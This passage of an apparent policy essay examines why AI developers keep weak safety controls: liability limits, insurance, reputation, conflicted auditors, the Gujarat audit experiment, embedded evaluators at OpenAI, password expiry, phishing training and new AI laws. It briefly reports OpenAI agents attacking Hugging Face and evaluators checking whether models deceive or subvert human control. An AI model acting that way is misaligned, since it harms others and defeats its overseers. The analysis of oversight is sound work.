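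Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, which limits how far it applies to the controls in safety frameworks. It assumes that accidents are numerous, that their cost rises in proportion to use, and that more training data makes them steadily rarer. It also assumes that the penalty for doing no additional safety training is mild. These assumptions probably hold for unqualified legal advice, but they don't hold for an AI system that helps someone release a pathogen. There might be one such event or none, and it could cost more than all the firms in the market are worth.

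### How a weak safety rule can backfire

If the incentives are too weak, a regulator can set a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, this minimum never reduces investment in safety, but setting it too high can drive away the provider or the firms. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a less encouraging result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which models one developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's AI system for a particular field.

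The developer first brings the technology to some level of safety and performance. The specialist can then raise both, but not lower them, and the two share the revenue. In the paper's simplest case, they split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and the cost of adding safety is the square of the amount added. Each company gets half a unit of revenue for every unit of safety it adds, so each adds 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

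Now suppose a regulator bars the specialist from selling a product with a safety level below 0.4. The product is already at 0.5, but the rule means the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will have to supply the whole 0.4 alone. The developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses 0.05 in revenue, so it is slightly better off. The specialist is much worse off, and the product's safety falls to 0.4.

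In this example, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing and a minimum above 0.5 makes the product safer. A minimum between those values does harm because it is strong enough to rely on but weaker than what the companies were already doing. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful minimum exists in every version of their model where costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation.

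The paper also finds that regulating both companies can leave both better off. If the developer has to bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist has to bring it to 1, each contributes 0.5. Each then makes 0.25 from safety after costs, compared with about 0.19 without regulation. The companies could not have reached this result by promising, because whichever moved last would have gained by contributing less.

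The disagreement with Tsoy is largely about what happens downstream when the developer cuts its own safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it starts from, so without a rule, any cut by the developer lowers the safety of the finished product by the same amount. A required minimum makes the cut profitable by forcing the specialist to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, firms pay the same price for every additional data point and aim for a fixed total, so they would make up the difference anyway. The provider therefore can't exploit a minimum set below that total.

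Tsoy also attributes the difference to the earlier paper's omission of competition and detailed bargaining. Bargaining is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because weak rules still backfired when Laufer and colleagues let the companies negotiate the revenue split after learning of the rule.

Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on the control. A travel agency can collect more examples of good answers about cancellations at a fairly steady cost. It would find it much harder to make someone else's AI model resist determined misuse, and in that case a rule that applied only to the agency might let the developer do less. Neither paper tests its model on data from real companies.

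### What developers pay now

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Tort, criminal and contract law all apply to AI companies, so victims can sue. To win, they may have to link their injury to a particular decision about the model's design, but much of how developers manage risk is not public. A developer can also blame the company that built the application, the organization that deployed it or the person who used it. Agents that act with little human supervision add to the uncertainty.

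Like the British bank customer, a claimant in this position must prove a fault in a system that only the other side can inspect. The comparison is imperfect because courts can order companies to hand over documents. Still, every step at which a claim can fail reduces the developer's expected share of the harm. If victims could trace half of all harm to a developer and won full compensation in 40% of those cases, the developer would expect to pay for a fifth of the harm.

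Some harms are especially unlikely to affect the developer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm. More generally, companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace.

Consumer protection law also lets an agency act without waiting for an injured person to prove a case. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and compel a company to hand over documents. State attorneys general have similar powers under state law.

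An investigation may not lead to a penalty. But a forced change of design could cost a developer more than a fine, and the power to demand documents directly addresses the problem of evidence. If agencies routinely read what developers wrote about their own controls, keeping a control that the company's own staff had called weak would become riskier, but putting such criticism in writing might become riskier too.

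Some families have sued the companion-chatbot service Character.AI over the deaths of minors who used it. But winning a case doesn't guarantee full payment. If a company goes bankrupt, people with claims against it compete with its other creditors for what is left, unless an insurer or another defendant pays.

A firm can't lose more than it is worth. In the Gordon-Loeb example, a firm that is legally responsible for the whole $40 million but has only $10 million will behave like the firm in the second row of the table. A large developer's limit is much higher, but so are the possible losses. If a catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage and the developer responsible was worth $1 trillion, it could bear at most a tenth of the loss, even if the courts worked perfectly. If the damage were $20 trillion, preventing it would be worth twice as much to society but no more to the developer. Liability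 is therefore weakest as an incentive against the disasters that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent.

Insurance could help in principle. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its client's controls and charge more for weak ones, and mandatory cover would provide money for victims. But insurance can also do harm, because a client whose premium doesn't depend on its behavior has less reason to be careful.

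Anderson and Moore explain why insurers were slow to cover computer security. Many firms run the same software, so one flaw can produce claims from all of them at once, and an insurer can't offset a bad year at one client with a good year at another. General-purpose AI has the same problem in a stronger form. Bengio and colleagues note that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and that a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. Insurers have good reason to exclude such losses or cap their payouts. The developer then bears the uninsured losses until it goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the rest.

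### Whether reputation makes up the difference

Lawsuits and fines are only part of what a failure costs a developer. Customers may leave and investors may lose confidence, so the developer's share of the harm could be much larger than its legal bill. If reputation is valuable enough, developers might already be about as careful as they should be.

The best evidence from computer security on who bears the harm is discouraging. Gordon and colleagues studied major breaches at the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus, the security company RSA and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Such breaches often reduced a company's earnings significantly that year, but usually had no significant long-term effect on measures such as stock market performance. The companies also raised their security spending sharply just afterward. Either they had underestimated the danger to their reputation, or it had not worried them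 enough to make them spend more earlier.

Four well-known companies are a small sample, and all of them survived. A study of companies that a breach had destroyed would have different results. AI developers may also depend more on trust than a department store does, especially when they sell to governments and banks.

Some evidence suggests that AI developers respond to more than the law. In 2025, for example, several added extra safeguards after tests for biological risk were inconclusive. Concern for reputation could explain this, but so could employees' convictions or the wish to keep regulators away. The Belfer Center's results suggest that reputation has less influence. A company worried about its reputation would have a reason to publicize its fixes, yet most of the serious findings in that study drew no specific public response.

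Like liability, the risk to a company's reputation probably works best at preventing visible failures that hurt its own customers. It does much less to prevent harm that nobody can trace, and a company can't lose more than it has, however large the harm.

A breach can also do serious harm to individuals within a firm. Gordon and colleagues found that major breaches often led to changes among a firm's senior executives, even when the firm recovered. An executive who expects to be blamed for a breach has a strong personal reason to prevent one, and an equally strong reason to choose controls that will look respectable afterwards. The same controls will serve both purposes only if the people assigning blame can tell good security from bad.

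## Why outsiders cannot tell a strong control from a weak one

Customers can't inspect a bank's software or watch an AI developer's classifiers deal with an attacker. People who can't see quality have trouble paying for it or punishing its absence. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how this can affect a whole market.

### The market for lemons

Anderson retells the argument with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, known as lemons, worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which cars are which, but the buyers don't. A buyer who thinks the two kinds are equally common will pay the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, and only lemons are for sale. Once buyers notice this, the price drops to $1,000.

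The collapse would happen even with few lemons. If a share *q* of the cars on offer are good, buyers will pay 1,000 + 2,000*q* dollars, which reaches $3,000 only when every car is good. With one lemon among a hundred cars, the price is $2,980, and an owner who insists on $3,000 still won't sell.

Real owners are often more willing to sell than that. If they would accept $1,900 for a good car, all 200 cars sell at $2,000. But if they won't take less than $2,500, the good cars stay off the market, even though buyers would pay $3,000 for a good car if they could recognize one.

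A car's quality is fixed before the sale, whereas a developer chooses how much to spend on safety. Suppose customers would pay a developer $10 million more for strong safeguards, which cost $6 million to build. If customers could recognize strong safeguards, the developer would build them and come out $4 million ahead. If they can't, and they think half of all developers have strong safeguards, they will pay every developer an extra $5 million. A developer with weak safeguards keeps the whole $5 million, and one with strong safeguards loses $1 million. Whatever share customers assume, building the safeguards leaves a developer $6 million worse off than not building them. Once customers realize this, they stop paying extra.

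The argument applies only to the part of an AI model's quality that is hard to see, and much of it is easy to see. Customers soon find out whether a model invents facts or refuses ordinary requests, and they can switch to another. But they are unlikely to find out whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker, or whether anybody reads the alerts from its monitors. Even the Belfer Center study, which looked for the companies' responses to serious findings, usually found none.

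### When the seller chooses the tester

The obvious remedy is to have an expert test the product and publish the result. The US government did this for secure computer systems under a standard known as the Orange Book. Anderson found many faults in the standard but thought its one great virtue was that the government both ran the evaluations and relied on the results.

The European equivalent made the vendor pay for the evaluation, and the *Common Criteria*, an international standard for certifying secure products, kept that rule. A vendor could now choose the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. The designers of the scheme expected this, so they required laboratories to hold a license and hoped that the threat of losing it would outweigh the commercial pressure.

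According to Anderson, who had worked on about half a dozen disputes over certified products by 2001, the certification scheme had not performed satisfactorily in any of them. The laboratories had mostly given their paying customers what they wanted, even when this conflicted with the interests of the people who would use the product. Disputes are likely to involve bad evaluations, so we can't tell from these cases how common bad evaluations were.

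A certificate can even leave the user worse off. Suppose somebody forges your digital signature, and your expert needs the product's technical documents to look for the flaw. A court may be less willing to order their release if the product has a Common Criteria certificate. Anderson suggests, in the voice of a cynic, that this is why the scheme's keenest supporters sold products meant to shift liability, satisfy due diligence or impress naive users.

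Website trust seals had a similar problem. TRUSTe, the best-known organization certifying websites' privacy practices, charged sites for its seal. In 2006 the economist Ben Edelman compared its list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The certified sites were worse because TRUSTe checked applicants too lightly to keep bad sites out, and a dubious site has more to gain from a seal than one that people already trust. Most certified sites were fine, but visitors were wrong to take the seal as a good sign.

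### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of this proves that payment corrupts testers, since those paid by clients may differ from other testers in many ways. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect directly in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would cost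 about 40,000. Some auditors evidently skipped the measurements. The regulators, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed the system for two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
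- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. The researchers called these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

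The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

| Result | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
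| Backcheck particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors reported compliance than backchecks did, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% of the backcheck readings exceeded it. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the reform probably changed auditors' behavior rather than attracting more honest auditors.

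Plants in the reformed system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

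The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though other evidence in the paper suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no backchecks, and even with backchecks, auditors would win business through a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned.

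The regulator's power to punish plants was probably essential too, since honest reports might have changed nothing if it had never used that power. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Security is harder to check than pollution. A pollution auditor can take a measurement with standard instruments and compare it with a legal limit, and a second team can repeat the measurement two weeks later. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack may still come tomorrow.

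Nobody can refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security, because they would have to find a secure system without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but those who claim such passwords are insecure can always answer that nobody has guessed this one yet.

By contrast, a single successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is *sufficient*. The list of measures a careful organization must take can therefore grow with new attacks, but no experience can justify removing one. Such a list can become impossible to follow. For example, using a different random password of moderate strength for each of 100 accounts would require memorizing the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi.

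People often make the weaker claim that a measure improves security. In principle, they could test it by comparing people who use the measure with people who don't. Better results among users would support the claim, but it could still be true if there were no difference, just as passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare the same until a ship sinks. When attacks are rare, even a large reduction in risk can be hard to detect. Suppose an attack hits one person in a million each year and a safeguard halves the risk. In a year-long trial with ten million people in each group, there would be about ten victims without the safeguard and five with it, on average, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. No such trial is possible for a catastrophe that has never happened.

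Testing a product before release has limits as well. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about 1%. (Anderson's own figures are 100,000 and 10%, which would need ten times as much testing.) The defender can report thousands of repairs and still be vulnerable to the attack. Anderson mentions some solutions, such as a single repair that removes a whole class of bugs.

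Herley's solution is to state in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. "This classifier reduces the risk of misuse" is too vague to refute, but "Skilled testers with a week and no inside knowledge will not get past this classifier" can turn out to be false, and a second team can repeat the test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes such assessments, with outside evaluators trying to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Passing shows only that those testers failed to refute the claim. But many useful claims are about the company's practices, for example that its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and these are easier to check.

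### Who tests AI developers in late 2026

Outsiders can check such claims only if developers give them access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that most outside assessments relied on public information and products. When developers granted more access, they usually did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. Developers could also influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether the evaluator published it.

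Until recently, outside evaluators could often test only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from a company's internal use of a model. Others depend on how well the company monitors its models and reacts to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, therefore wants *embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

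In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers endorsed the idea. Within days the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators that developers neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment that depends on the findings. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees doing similar work, including private conversations with staff. Developers could temporarily withhold sensitive details from publication but could not otherwise control what evaluators publish. Evaluators would also have legal protection from retaliation and funding that continued after an unflattering report.

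OpenAI started a pilot in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company, examining among other things whether training gives models a reason to subvert human control. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

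The nonprofit research lab Transluce has published more detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception. Transluce's staff will see models' unedited chains of thought and many records of earlier training and test runs. Transluce accepts no fee, though OpenAI provides the computing, equipment and workspace.

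OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on every request for further access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This last restriction is serious because the risks of internal use are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Transluce will still give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

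Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

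OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the work valuable, but considers the program a retreat from Altman's promise. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's planned approach will create meaningful oversight.

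### The Accord's auditors and the proposals for reform

OpenAI presents its pilot as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are final.

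*Frontier AI Auditing* is more ambitious. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including their security and internal use of models, and to report how much confidence each audit justifies on a four-level scale. The lowest level describes the best current practice. At the highest, which the researchers think is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. To keep auditors independent, the researchers propose standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

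Gujarat suggests some questions to ask of each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who checks the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | The regulator, but mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat after the reform | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings |
| Common Criteria | The vendor | The vendor | A licensing scheme that Anderson found ineffective |
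| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with Transluce | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Transluce has announced no repeat tests |
| The Accord | The company | Presumably the company | Not settled |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company, within limits | Open; other models under study | A new oversight body |

On the first two questions, the Accord's arrangement looks like Gujarat's before the reform. If companies can choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for being difficult will get less work. The new standards could help by limiting that choice or requiring repeat tests.

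Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. They model it on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies under a 2002 law. That body decides who may do the work, and it investigates and fines auditors. But companies still choose and pay their auditors under that law. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Auditors in Gujarat's old system could also lose their certification, and they made up readings anyway. An oversight body would probably need to repeat some of the auditors' work, not just check their paperwork.

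A standards body run by the industry could solve part of the payment problem. If all developers paid into a common fund, no single developer could cut off the income of an evaluator that criticized it. Industry control would still be a problem, because even competing developers share an interest in an easy test. The body would need people independent of the industry to assign the evaluators and decide what counts as a pass.

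Gujarat's accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. A pollution reading that differs from the backcheck is probably wrong. But an evaluator who finds a dangerous ability that a second team missed may have been better at elicitation, and would lose a bonus that depended on agreement. It would make more sense to reward evaluators for findings that another team can reproduce once it knows the method.

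### Confidentiality, expertise and the evaluators' own interests

Developers have a good reason to want a say in who examines them. An evaluator with an employee's access sees trade secrets, customers' data and details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues agree that much of this should stay confidential, but point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict contracts. They add that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site.

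Technology may also help. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to test proprietary models. This approach could keep the model secret from the tester and the test questions secret from the developer, so that the developer couldn't train the model to answer them. It would help little with staff interviews or a review of how the company handles warnings.

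Confidentiality justifies screening evaluators for security and removing dangerous details from their reports. It's a weaker reason to let the developer pick the evaluator, since a central body could assign one from a list of organizations that had passed the screening.

The shortage of expertise is a more serious obstacle, because random assignment works only if several evaluators could do the job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all trained to take the same measurements. OpenAI's pilot has four organizations that concentrate on different questions, so some subjects might have only one evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller organizations could form consortia, but warn that the supply of auditors has to grow quickly without getting worse. For now, repeating a sample of the tests may be more practical than assigning evaluators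 at random, because it needs a second team only occasionally.

Evaluators also have their own interests. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from Apollo, METR and Transluce, which could gain work and influence if auditing became standard. This is a reason for someone else to write the rules on auditors' independence, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

The AI Evaluator Forum has written such a set of rules, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to report the conditions of its pilot. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the rules have large gaps. They cover current employment by the developer but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. They require an evaluator to disclose if a competitor of the developer owns part of it, but don't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it. They also let the evaluator's donors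 hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister runs the company under review and offers him a job at four times his salary while he is still working on the report.

That invented example shows what the rules would permit, not what evaluators do. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's reasoning, and its recent report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research caused public concern, so dependence on a developer's cooperation doesn't always keep evaluators quiet. But readers can't tell from published reports what other evaluators softened or left out.

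Bak-Coleman's most difficult objection is that an evaluator that takes no money still needs the developer to invite it back. Rules for evaluators can't remove that pressure. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not finalized the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI can still decide how much access to give it for the second.

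## How checklists and legal duties preserve weak controls

An auditor who can't judge how well a control works can still check whether an organization has it. For example, an auditor can use a screenshot of a software setting to confirm that employees change their passwords every 90 days, but establishing whether the passwords would withstand an attack is much harder. Auditors, insurers and customers therefore tend to ask for controls that are easy to check. An organization that drops one may fail an audit, pay a higher premium or lose a contract, even if the control did nothing for security. This potential loss is the control's recognition value, *V* in the rule for switching.

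An organization that keeps a weak control usually also avoids the expense of replacing it, so it's hard to tell how much checklists and legal duties influence the decision. Their influence is easier to see with forced password changes, because dropping those saves everyone time.

### Forced password changes

For decades, many organizations made their employees choose a new password every few months. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) gives the two original reasons. If a list of passwords leaked, it would probably be out of date by the time an attacker obtained it. And an attacker who tried one password after another would take so long that the password would change before they guessed it. Many experts considered 90 days a reasonable compromise between security and convenience.

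The second reason is weaker than it sounds. Suppose an attacker can try a quarter of all possible passwords in 90 days. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it within about a year. If the user picks a new random password every 90 days, the attacker has a 25% chance in each period, and the chance of succeeding at least once in four periods is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Adding one random letter to the original password and never changing it would reduce the chance to about 4%.

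Real users don't pick random passwords. In 2010 the computer scientists Zhang, Monrose and Reiter studied old passwords from more than 7,700 university accounts. Given an earlier password, their program could guess the new one within seconds about 41% of the time. Many people had only changed a digit or a symbol. Attackers also use leaked lists of passwords, and Gerlitz and colleagues cite a security company's finding that half of the stolen credentials were used within twelve hours. A password change weeks later would come too late to prevent that.

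In 2016, the US standards agency NIST stopped advising organizations to force regular password changes, and its guidelines then said that organizations should not require them. The BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, still recommended changes "at appropriate intervals" in 2019. In early 2020, it told organizations to avoid changes based on time alone. It told them to look instead for signs of a stolen password, such as logins from two places at once, and to consider regular changes only if they could not do this.

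NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) went further, stating that organizations "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", although they must force a change if there is evidence that the password has been compromised. In NIST's terminology, "should not" discourages a practice, while "shall not" prohibits it for anyone who claims to follow the guidelines. A company that still forced regular changes could therefore conform to the old version but not the new one.

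Gerlitz and colleagues surveyed German companies eight months, two years and three years after the BSI's reversal, with 52, 63 and 80 respondents, and compared the results with 54 responses from 2019. In every survey, respondents described their company's password policy in their own words. By that measure, the share of companies that forced regular password changes fell from 72% in 2019 to 35% in January 2023. Respondents to the 2023 survey were also the first to be asked about this directly, and 45% said their companies still forced regular changes. The new advice had a large effect, but after three years some companies still hadn't adopted it.

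In 2023, 36 respondents explained why their companies still did it:

| Reason | Respondents | Main term in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| It improves security | 17 | *d*: they doubt that the control is weak |
| Official requirements | 5 | *V* |
| The chief executive or internal policy requires it | 4 | Mixed |
| Customers require it | 3 | *V* |
| No alternative in place yet | 4 | *S* |
| They consider it best practice | 2 | *d* |
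| The company is phasing it out | 1 | *S* and *V* |

Only about a quarter of these answers give outsiders' demands as the reason, and about half give belief in the control. But the two may be connected, because people who have seen a rule in official standards for twenty years have some grounds to think it works. Standards still disagreed in 2023, and some respondents pointed to the payment card industry's security standard, which still required regular password changes. The respondent whose company was phasing them out said the auditor still had to be convinced.

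The researchers recruited respondents through the BSI's newsletter, so the sample isn't typical of German companies. The newsletter's readers should have been among the first to hear of the new advice, but in 2020 a quarter of respondents did not know about it. Its readers may also tend to add every precaution they can. *Investigating the Password Policy Practices of Website Administrators* (2023) reports similar problems from interviews with 11 American website administrators. Some still forced password changes, many did not know the current advice or misunderstood it, and many accepted their software's default settings.

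### Phishing training that barely works

In phishing, an attacker sends an email that tricks the recipient into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organizations send their own staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this practice at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical center, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025).

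The trial covered about 19,800 employees and eight monthly campaigns in 2023. The center randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked on a fake link saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email that had fooled them.

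Trained employees' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average. How convincing the email was mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about a change in vacation policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. An attacker may need only one person to click. The relative reduction in the trial was about 9.5%, so an email that would fool 100 people in a company without training would still fool around 90 of them with it.

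One reason is that employees completed only 24% of training sessions. Depending on the version, they closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases. Those who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who had started one without finishing it. This may be because they learned something or because they were already more conscientious.

Employees also had to take a general security course once a year. Those who had taken it recently were no better at spotting fake emails than those who had taken it many months earlier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, because nobody assigned the timing at random and every employee had taken the course at some point. The comparison would also miss any benefit that lasted for years.

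Ho and colleagues conclude that phishing training in its usual form is unlikely to be worth the considerable time and effort it takes. But a hospital that agreed could not easily stop, because the US health department recommends annual training and monthly fake phishing emails for medium and large healthcare organizations. Companies also run training to satisfy regulations and insurers' guidelines, and UC San Diego Health ran its own program partly to meet external requirements. After a breach, a hospital that had canceled its training would have to explain why it had ignored official advice, while one that had kept it could show attendance records.

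### How safety rules pile up

Workplace safety researchers call the result *safety clutter*, which Rae and colleagues defined in 2018 as procedures, documents, roles and activities that accumulate in the name of safety but don't make operations safer. Rae and Provan later distinguished "safety work", which is managing safety and demonstrating it to others, from "the safety of work", which is whether people get hurt.

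In *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in the Australian construction industry, including contractors, clients, regulators and union representatives. Four or five outside auditors reviewed one contractor's safety system within a year, and the contractor kept rewriting it because the auditors disagreed about what it should contain. Another company still required drivers to fill in a form about their journey after it had installed real-time vehicle tracking.

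Workers on building sites must also follow written statements of how to do dangerous jobs safely. An employers' representative said these had grown to between 60 and 90 pages, and that everyone knew nobody read them. Companies responded by adding a short card on the same hazards for workers to fill in before a job, but they did not shorten the statements. Each document was probably a sensible response to a real problem, but workers now had two to deal with and still didn't read the longer one.

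Safety clutter builds up because adding a rule is easier than removing one. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* quotes researchers who found that none of the organizations they studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that after a serious accident, companies often impose a broad new rule even on work that doesn't carry the risk. Herley's argument about security also applies to safety rules, since years without an accident can't show which rules were unnecessary.

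Most of this evidence is the opinion of people in the industry about what is useless, and they could be wrong. Lim and colleagues warn that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove supposed clutter, and that some of it may protect people. The password and phishing research is stronger because researchers measured what the controls achieved.

### What AI laws require

Until recently, AI developers chose their own safety rules and faced no legal penalty for breaking them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to change that. Such a law can require a developer to publish a safety framework, to follow the framework it has published, or to reach a given level of safety whatever the framework says. A developer with a weak framework could meet the first two requirements without making anyone safer.

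California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish and comply with a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the requirements as ones "that companies can fill in as they establish best practices". A developer can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

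Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify that companies comply. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Gavin Newsom, the California governor who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". Outside auditors under the White House Accord might uncover some violations, but the Accord is voluntary.

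New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must publish a report on each model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a framework. The state opened registration in November. A week later, the attorney general set up a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

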